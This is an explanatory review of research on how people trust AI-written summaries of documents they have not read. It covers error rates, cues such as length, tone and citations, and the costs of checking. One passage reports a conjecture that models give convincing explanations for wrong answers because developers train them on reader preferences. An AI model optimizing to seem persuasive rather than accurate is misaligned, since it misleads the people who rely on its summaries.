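# How people judge AI summaries of documents they have not read, and whether cited passages and quizzes help

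## Trust, reliance and the ways a summary can be wrong

An AI summary is a short version of a document that a language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) writes and that people use in place of the original. A tenant relies on one when they give a forty-page lease to a chatbot, read the one-page summary and sign the lease. People use summaries of insurance policies, workplace rules, medical notes and company reports the same way. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and medicine study what leads readers to believe these summaries and test designs that might help, such as printing the supporting passage beside each statement or quizzing readers on the content. A design works if readers accept correct statements and reject wrong ones.

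The tenant is in an unusual position for someone taking advice from software. A radiologist who sees a program's assessment of a scan can also look at the scan, and often has an opinion before the assessment appears. Much research on reliance assumes something similar. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about fifty papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes a measure that credits people with "correct self-reliance" when their own first answer is right, the AI's advice is wrong, and they keep their answer. The tenant has no first answer, and if the summary gives a notice period of two months, knows nothing that would contradict it. The same would be true of one month or three. General knowledge can expose an absurd claim, such as a notice period of nine years, but not much else. To reject a false but ordinary statement on good grounds, the tenant has to read the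 lease, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

### What to measure

Trust is a reader's belief that a summary, or the system that wrote it, is correct. Reliance is the reader's behavior, such as accepting a statement, rejecting it or acting on it. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check AI answers about news articles after making 30% of the answers wrong. They measured trust with a questionnaire and reliance by how often people accepted an answer.

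Unlike these two numbers, the remaining measures depend on whether the answers were right. Calibration is the match between how much readers trust or accept a summary and how often it is right. Discrimination is how much more readily a reader accepts correct statements than wrong ones. Its simplest measure is the acceptance rate for correct statements minus the rate for wrong ones. Overreliance means accepting wrong statements, and underreliance means rejecting correct ones. The error detection rate is the share of wrong statements that readers reject.

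Suppose the summary of the lease has ten statements, seven right and three wrong, and three readers read it. Reader A accepts all ten. Reader B accepts five of the right statements and two of the wrong ones. Reader C accepts only the seven right ones.

| | Reader A | Reader B | Reader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements accepted | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct statements accepted | 7 of 7 (100%) | 5 of 7 (71%) | 7 of 7 (100%) |
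| Wrong statements accepted (overreliance) | 3 of 3 (100%) | 2 of 3 (67%) | 0 of 3 (0%) |
| Correct statements rejected (underreliance) | 0 of 7 (0%) | 2 of 7 (29%) | 0 of 7 (0%) |
| Error detection rate | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| Discrimination | 0 points | 5 points | 100 points |
| Decisions that were right | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

B accepts right and wrong statements at nearly the same rate, so picking seven statements at random would work about as well. B looks well calibrated because B accepts 70% of the statements and 70% of them are accurate. But B makes fewer right decisions than A, who accepts everything without thinking, because B catches one error and rejects two correct statements. B's result may still be better than A's if the error B catches is important enough, and it probably is if the summary had the rent wrong.

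All three readers could rate their trust in the summary as 5 on a scale from 1 to 7. We couldn't calculate discrimination, overreliance, underreliance or the error detection rate from those ratings, because each requires knowing which statements were wrong and what the reader did with them. Calibration compares trust with the summary's accuracy, which a questionnaire given to readers can't measure. Satisfaction is an even less direct measure, since a tenant with the wrong notice period in mind can stay satisfied until the day of moving out. An increase in trust can even be some reason for concern. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on people who supervise automatic systems, cites earlier work in which higher trust went with poorer monitoring.

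Two difficulties remain with scoring statements as right or wrong. Many statements are partly right ("two months' notice, by email", where the lease requires a letter), and Passi and colleagues point out that most studies ignore this. They also discuss Fok and Weld's distinction between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by its strategy. If a system is right 99.999% of the time and a person 60%, accepting the system's answer is a sensible strategy even when the answer turns out to be false. The definitions in this report are based on outcome, so "overreliance" means accepting a wrong statement, whether or not it was sensible to accept it.

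Scoring each statement separately is still much safer than asking for one verdict on the whole summary. Under the usual strict rule, a single unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful to its source. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether human annotators apply that rule. Five language models rated every sentence in four collections of summaries that people had already labelled faithful or unfaithful. In two collections, the human label followed the average sentence rating more closely than the worst one, whichever model did the rating. In the other two, this held for three of the five models. A person then checked a sample of 78 sentences that all five models had rated unfaithful, taken from summaries people had labelled faithful, and found that 61 were unfaithful. People seem to pass a summary when most of it is right, even though the sentence that is wrong may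 be an important one, such as the one about the deposit in a summary of a tenant's lease.

### Five kinds of error

A *contradiction* conflicts with the document. For example, the lease gives the landlord thirty days to return the deposit, but the summary says fourteen. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) lists changed quantities, reversed causes and reordered events among the subtle distortions in model-written summaries, and describes them as hard to detect reliably. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of language models on Korean court work, includes a larger reversal. The Supreme Court had rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back, but one model accepted a summary that said the Supreme Court had agreed with the lower court. The false details were plausible because they were all close to real legal doctrine.

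An *unsupported addition* is a statement in the summary for which the document gives no basis, such as "the landlord repaints the flat between tenancies" when the lease has no clause on painting. AI scribes, which turn medical consultations into clinical notes, can make such additions too. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that two of the three products they audited wrote up physical examinations for consultations held by telephone. In one of these consultations, the clinician had said that an examination was impossible. Software that checks whether a source implies a sentence may not catch such additions. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of AI summaries of clinical trials, unsupported claims were the dominant failure, and the automatic scores had a correlation of about zero with the annotators' ratings of this failure.

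An *omission* is something that matters in the document but is missing from the summary. For example, a summary of a lease might not mention that the lease renews for a year unless the tenant objects in writing by 1 March. Every statement in the summary can still be correct, which leaves the reader nothing to reject, so the measures in the table above do not detect the error. Even physicians found only about a quarter to a third of planted omissions when they reviewed notes without the source, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026).

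*Overgeneralisation* drops the limits on a claim. For example, a lease that permits one cat with the landlord's written consent might be summarised as "pets are allowed". *Generics in science communication* (2026) raises the same concern about research findings, which chatbots may summarise more broadly than the scientists behind them would accept. The lease error could also be classed as an omission, since the condition is missing, so annotators have to settle such cases by convention.

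A *shift of emphasis* leaves each statement correct but changes what seems important. The summary has three sentences on the shared garden and half a sentence on the penalty for leaving early. Position in the document may contribute to this. Penalties in a lease tend to come late, and *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports that summaries resembled the beginning of the source slightly more than the middle or the end. Average similarity ranged from 0.83 to 0.86 for the beginning and from 0.82 to 0.84 for the rest.

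### How often current summaries contain errors

Published error rates run from under 2% to 97%, and much of the spread comes from what researchers count.

The largest regular measurement of hallucination, meaning content that the source does not support, is a leaderboard kept by Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting it. In the version introduced in late 2025, models summarise more than 7,700 texts from law, medicine, finance and other fields. The longest texts have 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), more than a long lease. Vectara's detector gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and a summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, had a hallucination rate of 3.3%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%, and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%. Rates were higher for longer and more complex texts. These models are now a year old, and the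 results depend on the detector's accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper by Vectara's researchers, gives the limitations of current detection methods as the reason for building another. The score also doesn't measure whether a summary omits something important.

Liu and colleagues compared human summaries with those of models from 2026, using raters who didn't know who or what had written each one. The sources included very long Chinese fiction and EU legal texts in 24 languages. Raters ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher than the humans on coherence. These results don't give an error rate, but they indicate that a model's summary can be more coherent than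 a human's and still be less informative and faithful.

The most careful count of errors in products on sale covers AI scribes, which summarize a conversation rather than a long document. Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three products and got 565 notes. The AI model Claude Opus 5 proposed thousands of candidate errors, and two AI reviewers, Claude Opus 5 again and GPT-5.5, tried to refute each one that looked important. By this strict standard, 31.3% of notes had at least one error, or 24.8% excluding invented identities and dates, which a linked patient record would have filled in. Two clinicians, one independent of the study, upheld 32 of the 33 findings they sampled. When the researchers gave the reviewers a lenient instruction about what counts as an error for a sample of the same notes, and changed nothing else, the share of candidate errors that counted rose from 9.3%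 to 79.0%. Depending on the standard, 28% to 97% of the sampled notes contained an error.

The unit of counting matters as much as the standard. Fox and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which fifty doctors checked 12,999 sentences of model-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. If a note has twenty sentences and errors fall independently, about 26% of notes would have at least one hallucination, which is close to one note in three. The two studies counted different things, so the closeness of the figures is partly luck. Still, a good share of summaries can contain an error even when nearly every sentence is right.

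Models probably invent more when they summarize longer documents. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested question answering rather than summaries, and found that most models invented more as the supplied text grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens, although one, Qwen3-Next-80B, invented much less.

None of these figures comes from lease summaries. A rough guess based on them is that between one in thirty and one in three lease summaries contain an unsupported or false statement, not counting omissions.

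### Why rare errors may be harder to catch

Experiments on reliance usually use summaries with an error rate much higher than 1.47%. Many plant errors in about a third of the items so that participants see enough of them to study. At 1.47%, one sentence in 68 is wrong, so a participant who judged ten sentences would see no errors 86% of the time, and experimenters would learn very little from the session. But people may behave differently when errors are rare.

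People miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous, knowing the proportions in advance. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, students missed 51.1% of them on average, and a majority vote among seven students did worse than a single student. As cancerous cells became more common, miss rates fell and false alarms rose. So when targets are rare, people are more likely to answer "nothing wrong here" whether or not a target is present. If the same applies to summaries, readers would accept more statements, both correct and wrong, when errors are rare. Whether the effect carries over from glancing at cells to checking a lease is an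 open question.

Studies of people who supervise machines have similar findings. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites work in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people get worse at picking out infrequent signals over a session, and operators of systems that almost never fail tend to underestimate the chance of failure.

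Some of this slackening is reasonable. Models of how operators monitor a system commonly assume that the attention people give to information depends on its expected value and the cost of getting it, as *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* explains. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, turns the idea into a formula. Let q be the share of drafts that contain an error, k the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, R the minutes needed to repair it, and c the minutes lost later if it gets through. The best checking time is then

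V = k · ln(q / q₀), with q₀ = k / (c − R),

and zero whenever q is below q₀. With Lijo's illustrative values (k = 5, R = 10, c = 600), the threshold q₀ is about 0.85%. A sensible checker would spend about 18 minutes on a draft if 30% of drafts had an error, 6 minutes if 3% did, and none at all below the threshold.

The formula assumes that the checker knows the error rate. Someone who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value will save about 12 minutes of checking per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. Lijo tested this on AI reviewers, so the result isn't direct evidence about people. Reviewers given the falsely low rate checked seven fewer of the nine figures than reviewers given the true rate. They let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, while reviewers given the true rate let none through. Employers who want human checkers face a related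 problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) shows mathematically that if pay depends only on how accurate the finished work is, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves.

A lower detection rate does not necessarily mean more harm, because the summary may also contain fewer errors. Suppose readers catch 60% of errors when 30% of statements are wrong, but only 20% when 1.5% are wrong. They accept 12 wrong statements per hundred in the first case and about one in the second. An experiment with many planted errors can still show which of two designs helps readers catch more of them, but the same readers would probably catch a smaller share of the errors in an ordinary summary.

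## How readers judge a summary they do not check

A tenant who hasn't read a lease can still judge a summary of it by how well it reads, how long it is, how confident its wording is, whether it has citations, and whether the same chatbot was right last time. Psychologists call these cues. A cue tracks accuracy if it appears more often with correct statements than with wrong ones. A reader who relies on cues that don't track accuracy will accept correct and wrong statements at about the same rate.

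Most experiments on cues used answers to questions rather than summaries of documents. Readers are in a similar position in both cases, though, because they have a text written by a model and usually nothing to compare it with.

### What readers can tell from the text alone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the US to estimate how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 questions. Some groups got multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others got trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. In the first experiment, each answer came with the model's usual explanation. Few participants knew the exam subjects well, and those with trivia questions were told not to look anything up, so both groups mostly had to rely on the explanation.

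The researchers measured discrimination with a statistic called AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a reader had more confidence in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Participants scored about 0.6. Language models assign a probability to each answer they could give. On the same questions, these probabilities, which participants never saw, had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. The explanations did not convey most of this information about which answers were doubtful in a form that readers could use.

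Participants also trusted the exam answers more than they should have. For GPT-3.5, the researchers grouped participants' judgments by stated confidence and compared the confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. The average gap was about 29 points, mostly because confidence was too high. This is partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models got only 50% to 63% right, and someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would have expected more. If 98% of the sentences in a lease summary are correct, the same confidence might be about right or even too low.

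People's weak ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones is harder to explain away. For GPT-3.5's answers, people who expected to get more than half of such questions right themselves scored only 0.600, while the rest scored 0.579, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Confident tone, length and fluency

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some explanations were long, some were short, and some gave only the answer and the expression of certainty. For all three models, participants' confidence in the answers rose with each level of certainty. Whether this response to expressed doubt helps people depends on whether the model expresses doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong.

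To test what happens when a model's tone matches its confidence, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording fit the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" for an answer the model had given a low probability. Both calibration and discrimination improved. A confident tone can therefore be a good cue if developers tie it to a reliable estimate of accuracy. Participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, because they could now see that an answer might be wrong but had nothing to replace it with. A tenant who doubts the notice period in a lease summary is better off, because they can open the lease.

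Longer explanations also made people more confident in GPT-3.5's answers, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while bare answers were about nine words. People trusted the long explanations most and the bare answers least. The AUC, which measures how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare answers.

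Steyvers and colleagues offer two conjectures about why models write such convincing explanations for wrong answers. The first is that developers train models on people's preferences, and people prefer detailed explanations. The second is that a model that has given an answer tends to continue with text that fits it, whether or not the answer is right. If the first is correct, length will become a worse cue to accuracy the more developers train for what readers like.

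Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, looked at length and error detection more directly. They gave 24 professionals 15 short reasoning problems, each with an analysis and a conclusion written by GPT-5, and asked whether each response was correct. Eight were. In the other seven, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong and left the reasoning unchanged. They then sorted the responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. The discrimination figures below are the first row of the table minus the second.

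| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted | 71.5% | 81.1% | 79.5% |
| Wrong responses accepted | 75.5% | 45.8% | 69.3% |
| Discrimination | −4.0 points | 35.3 points | 10.2 points |

People caught 54% of the errors in medium-length responses, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. This is thin evidence that summaries should be of medium length. There were only seven wrong responses, two or three in each group, so a single easy-to-spot error could produce the whole pattern. The 95% intervals are also wide, running from 36% to 71% for medium responses and from 17% to 49% for long ones.

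The low detection rates are more interesting than the differences between them, because each wrong response contradicted itself and participants could have found the error without an outside source. Some did, including one who remarked on "a switch at the end", but many accepted a conclusion that the previous paragraph had argued against.

A summary's length affects its accuracy in a way these experiments don't measure. Readers who take length as a sign of care are right that a longer summary leaves out less, but it is also more likely to contain a hallucination because it has more statements that could be wrong. At the earlier rate of hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, and again assuming independent errors, about 14% of ten-sentence summaries and 45% of forty-sentence summaries would contain at least one.

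Fluency has had less direct testing. *Beyond "Hallucinations"* (2025), a conceptual paper, lists fluency, familiarity and emotional resonance as reasons people accept an output that feels right. Fluency used to be a reasonable sign that a writer knew the subject, since someone who writes clearly about leases has often read some. That probably doesn't hold for language models, which write fluently about almost any subject. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the most coherent summaries weren't the most faithful.

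### Accepting answers that people could have worked out

Participants in these studies may have judged answers by their surface only because they couldn't check them. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people on puzzles they could in principle solve themselves, but where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

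In three experiments, a total of 1,372 participants could use or ignore a chatbot based on GPT-4o that was available beside the puzzles. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short rationale.

The first experiment had 359 participants. Those with access to the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the puzzles. They followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, a discrimination of about 13 points. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with it solved 71.0% when its answers were right and 31.5% when its answers were wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident than people without it (77.0% versus 65.3%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

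Across all three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, they adopted that answer 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and solved the puzzle in 19.7% of cases, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. The error detection rate, which counts both kinds of rejection, was 26.8%.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of thinking for themselves. The 73.2% probably overstates how often this happens. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to come up with on their own, so some participants would have given the same answers without it. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence, because Shaw and Nave randomized who had the chatbot and when it was wrong. That fall averages over all the puzzles, including the many on which people never consulted the chatbot,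 so the effect was presumably larger when they did.

People scrutinized answers more when they had a reason to. In the third experiment, one group earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and got immediate feedback. This group rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the control group rejected 20.0%. It also accepted slightly more of the right ones (92.2% against 87.6%), so the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was about 35 percentage points, compared with about 8 in the control group. The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. A tenant relying on a summary of a lease has a lot of money at stake but gets no feedback, or gets it only when giving notice two years later.

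Time pressure made people worse at the puzzles. With thirty seconds per puzzle, participants who consulted the chatbot followed it on 67.4% of the puzzles where it was right and 72.3% of those where it was wrong. The difference may be due to chance, but participants showed no sign of being able to tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones.

### Past experience and general trust in AI

Past experience with a tool seems to be a much better guide to its accuracy than the length of its answers. If a chatbot has been right 95 times out of 100, it will probably be right next time. But this only helps readers decide how confident to be in the summary overall. The track record is the same for the summary's correct and incorrect statements, so it can't help the tenant identify the wrong one.

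Readers also learn the track record only from errors they notice. Suppose 2% of the statements a reader relies on are wrong, the reader checks one in ten statements, and checking a wrong statement reveals the error 70% of the time. After a hundred statements, there is an 87% chance that the reader has caught no errors. If 10% of the statements were wrong, the chance would still be about 50%. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of accuracy for someone who rarely checks. Checking only the first few statements, as some readers of contracts do, also provides weak evidence. Five statements will all be correct 90% of the time at an error rate of 2%, and 59% of the time at an error rate of 10%.

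Shaw and Nave's first experiment had a similar problem. Participants got no feedback, and those who happened to face more wrong answers from the chatbot were not significantly less confident at the end.

People notice some errors in daily life, but probably not a representative sample of them. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. About two thirds of the users had come across hallucinations, and over half of those said they had recognised them by the poor quality of the content. Hallucinations in good prose would be harder to recognise, so people may not count them when estimating how often the tool is wrong.

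Of the users, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small drop and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported a large drop hadn't known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example. One was especially worried because they had had AI summarise so many texts.

People also bring a general level of trust in AI to tools they have never used. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people with more of this trust did better than others when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. They relied on the chatbot more but were no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

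Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, found that AI summaries can also shift opinions. They showed 2,004 people mock search pages on four disputed health topics, with either no AI summary, one that stressed benefits, or one that stressed harms. A change of emphasis, without any false statement, was enough to move people's attitudes towards the side the summary took, by about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. On several measures the shift was larger among people who trusted AI more. Summaries at the top of the page also moved attitudes somewhat more than those in the middle, although position has no bearing on accuracy.

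### Citations as a cue

Unlike the other cues, a citation gives the reader a way to check the summary. It can also affect readers who never follow it. They may see a bracketed number after a statement and conclude that the statement has support, or that it is probably fine because someone else could check it.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested the effects of a citation's presence and its quality separately. They recruited 303 people online, and each asked ten questions of their own choosing. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4, answered in at most three sentences. Participants were randomly assigned to see zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers such as [1]. Holding the mouse over a number showed the web address. Some people saw valid addresses, which came from a Google search for pages relevant to the answer. Others saw addresses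 taken at random from other participants' questions. After each answer, people rated how much they trusted it from 1 to 10.

Citations raised trust even when they were random, and five raised it no more than one did. Random citations raised trust less than valid ones. The two kinds looked the same until someone pointed at the citation number, so the difference must come from the people who did that, unless it is due to chance. Someone who found one absurd citation may also have trusted later answers less without checking again.

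Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%, although 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least one. This is a loose measure, because moving the mouse over a citation's number and seeing an address counted as checking. The experiment didn't record whether anyone read a source.

People who checked citations gave lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues interpret this to mean that people check the answers they already doubt, drawing on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that to trust someone is to stop monitoring them. But checking could also lower trust, because someone who finds that a citation is irrelevant has good reason to trust the answer less. Answers whose random citations people had checked got an average rating of 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers with no citations. So a random citation seems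 to lose its benefit once someone checks it, leaving trust about where it would have been without a citation.

Even the valid citations may not have supported the answers. The researchers found them by searching for pages that matched an answer GPT-4 had already written. The pages were about the right subject, but nobody established that they supported the answer. The experiment measured trust, which rose whether or not the citation justified it. It didn't score the answers for accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether citations helped anyone reject a wrong one.

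*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found a similar result in a larger experiment with a representative US sample. Links and citations, even incorrect or invented ones, increased trust in AI search results.

The evidence on whether readers can rely on citations in current products comes mainly from AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places among its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, split these summaries into 98,020 claims and found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of them. This isn't an error rate, because a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. The credibility of the sources was largely unrelated to how faithfully the summaries represented them, so a reader who sees a respected hospital cited learns very little about whether its page supports the claim.

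A missing citation may be slightly more informative. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined AI Overviews for 3,481 medical questions and found that 327 of the overviews cited no sources. Overviews were less likely to cite sources when questions were longer, more complex or riskier, but they still gave an answer. If models also make more mistakes on such questions, which seems likely, a medical summary without citations deserves extra suspicion. The other overviews cited 8.5 sources on average, and probably few patients open all of them.

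### How often people open the sources

In ordinary use, people open cited sources even less often than Ding's participants moved the mouse over them. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in 1% of visits to results pages that had one. They clicked a search result in 8% of visits to these pages, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an AI Overview. Pew Research Center also reports that people very rarely clicked the cited sources, based on the browsing records of 900 US adults from March 2025. The two analyses probably use the same records, so they shouldn't count as independent findings.

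Newer figures suggest a small recovery. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews CTR shows early signs of recovery* reports data from the marketing agency Seer Interactive, in which the click-through rate on searches with an AI Overview rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 2.4% in February 2026. Pages cited in the overview had a rate of about 2.1%, and pages that appeared without a citation had a rate of about 0.9%. These rates measure clicks per appearance of a page, so we can't compare them directly with the 1% of visits, though both are small.

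Readers check references somewhat more often with chatbots, at least when researchers are watching. In the user study in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), ChatGPT had the highest rates, with participants hovering over references about 22% of the time and clicking about 12% of the time. Satisfaction was high for all the chatbots, even those with less accurate references, as we would expect if participants mostly didn't look at the references.

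Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking, because some people click to read more, and others check by running a second search or asking someone. The difference in clicks between pages with and without AI Overviews also doesn't establish that the overviews cause people to click less, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than others. A 1% click rate would be alarming for questions about leases, but it is probably fine for the many searches about things like a museum's opening hours, where an error does little harm.

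### When not checking is reasonable

Checking takes time, and most statements are right. A simple condition for when a check is worth its cost is

p × q × L > c,

where p is the chance that the summary is wrong on the point, q the chance that a check reveals the error if there is one, L the loss from acting on the error, and c the cost of the check. The left side is the loss that a check can be expected to prevent. Lijo's formula in the previous section gives the best amount of time to spend on checking, while this one gives only the choice between checking and not checking. It assumes that the reader can still avoid the loss after finding the error, so a check is worth much less after the tenant has signed.

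Suppose the summary gives a notice period, there is a 2% chance that it is wrong, and a check would catch the error 70% of the time. Getting it wrong would cost the tenant $1,000 in extra rent. Then

0.02 × 0.70 × $1,000 = $14.

The check is worth up to $14 to the tenant, or 28 minutes if the tenant's time is worth $30 an hour. Reading all forty pages might take an hour, which is too long for this one point, so relying on the summary would be sensible even though it is sometimes wrong. Spending the hour would be worthwhile only if the chance of an error were above about 4.3%.

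This understates the case for reading the lease, because one reading checks every point in the summary. If the summary has two points worth $1,000 each and eight worth $50 each, all with the same p and q, the expected savings are $28 + $5.60 = $33.60, slightly more than the $30 the hour costs. Reading can also reveal points the summary left out. With figures this close, a tenant could reasonably read the lease or skip it.

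A cited passage can make checking worthwhile by lowering c. If the notice clause appears beside the statement and takes a minute to read, the check costs 50 cents and is worth making whenever p is above about 0.07%. The passage might also lower q, since a clause on page 30 could override the one displayed, but even if q fell to 40%, the check would be worth $8. With only a source link, the tenant doesn't have to look for the document but still has to find the clause in it, which might take five minutes and cost $2.50.

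All this depends on the reader estimating p well, and the cues described above can distort that estimate. Suppose a fluent summary with a citation leads the tenant to put the chance of an error at 0.2% when it is really 2%. The check now seems to be worth $1.40, so the tenant won't spend $2.50 on following the link. The check is really worth $14, so skipping it loses the tenant $11.50 on average. A citation can therefore make readers less likely to check, even though it lowers the cost of checking, if it lowers their estimate of p by a larger proportion.

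An overly suspicious reader also loses money. A tenant who puts p at 20% will value the check at $140 and may spend an hour reading the lease for this one point, which costs $16 more than it saves.

A cue that did track accuracy would help readers decide what to check. Suppose the summary hedged one statement in nine, and 10% of the hedged statements were wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. The overall error rate would still be 2%. With the same q and L, a check would be worth $70 on a hedged statement and $7 on any other, so a reader whose checks cost $10 each should check only the hedged statements. Without the cue, the reader would value every check at $14 and make them all, although eight in nine would be worth less than they cost.

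The condition also leaves out two things that matter beyond the tenant's case. First, the person who decides whether to check may not be the one who bears the loss. An employee who passes on an AI summary of a safety policy might rationally skip a check that the rest of the company would want done. Second, each check gives the reader some information about how often the tool is wrong. Someone who never checks because p seems low has no way to find out that it is higher.

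### When people say they check

In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 38% of respondents said they always verify ChatGPT's output, 51% said they verify it selectively, and 11% said they never do. The 38% is hard to reconcile with the click rates above. People may check in ways that leave no click, and many respondents were students or professionals thinking of work that someone would grade or use. But people also tend to describe their habits as better than they are, and the researchers had no chat logs to compare with the answers.

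The reasons people gave for checking are more useful than the percentages, and they roughly match the formula. A quarter of the respondents said that whether they checked depended on the consequences of an error. They checked for university essays and at work, but not for simple facts or matters of no personal importance. One respondent checked more when a mistake would have a greater impact, when their own knowledge was no help, and when the answer seemed illogical. The first reason is L, and the other two are ways of estimating p. Hardly anyone seems to have mentioned q, the chance that a check would find the error, although one person objected that Google isn't always right either.

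Another respondent wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", and gave a figure of 70% to 80% for important matters. These figures make sense as a description of how the respondent relies on answers, but not as estimates of accuracy, which doesn't depend on how much an error matters. The respondent accepts the answer when L is small and examines it more closely when L is large, and calls both of these trust. Surveys that ask people how much they trust AI probably collect many answers like this.

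Several people relied on intuition and checked only when an answer seemed strange. This will catch a summary that wrongly gives a notice period of nine years, but miss one that wrongly gives two months. Ryser and colleagues recommend intuition as a quick filter, especially where checking isn't feasible, but warn that it can create unwarranted confidence. The warning seems more important than the recommendation when the reader hasn't seen the document.

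Some respondents said both that they always verify ChatGPT's output and that they accept its summaries without question. They may not think a summary could be wrong, since the model has the text and only has to shorten it. One respondent who was unsure whether they had encountered hallucinations used ChatGPT to shorten texts they had written themselves. That use is fairly safe because the author of a text will notice if the short version has changed its meaning, whereas a tenant reading a summary of a lease someone else wrote may not.

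## When people accept machine summaries of contracts

Most people who accept a standard contract, such as a website's terms, don't read it. Estimates of how many people open online terms or privacy policies range from under 1% to about 20%, according to the Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer comprehension of online contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a report on six experiments that the British government commissioned. The share who read them must be lower. US law nevertheless holds people responsible for reading and understanding a contract before they sign it (Huang, August and Sundaram, *TermSight*, 2026).

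People in the British experiments knew that questions about the material were coming, and they earned about 10 pence for each correct answer. This gave them a small incentive to open the documents, which readers don't usually have, but only 16% opened a shop's privacy policy when the page had an ordinary link to it, and about 10% opened the policy of a price comparison site. In another of the experiments, people who had a shop's full terms in front of them got 0.9 more questions right than people who had only a link, which earned them about 9 pence more.

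Expected length also seems to put people off. When the link came with a note that the shop's policy took less than five minutes to read, about a third of people opened it, twice as many as before. Many real contracts take longer. *Do you trust me now?*, a Terry College of Business article about research at the University of Georgia, reports that the average social media contract has 6,712 words. That takes about 25 minutes to read at 265 words a minute. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Improving consumer understanding of contractual terms and privacy policies* (2019), a guide for businesses based on the experiments, recommends that speed for such estimates.

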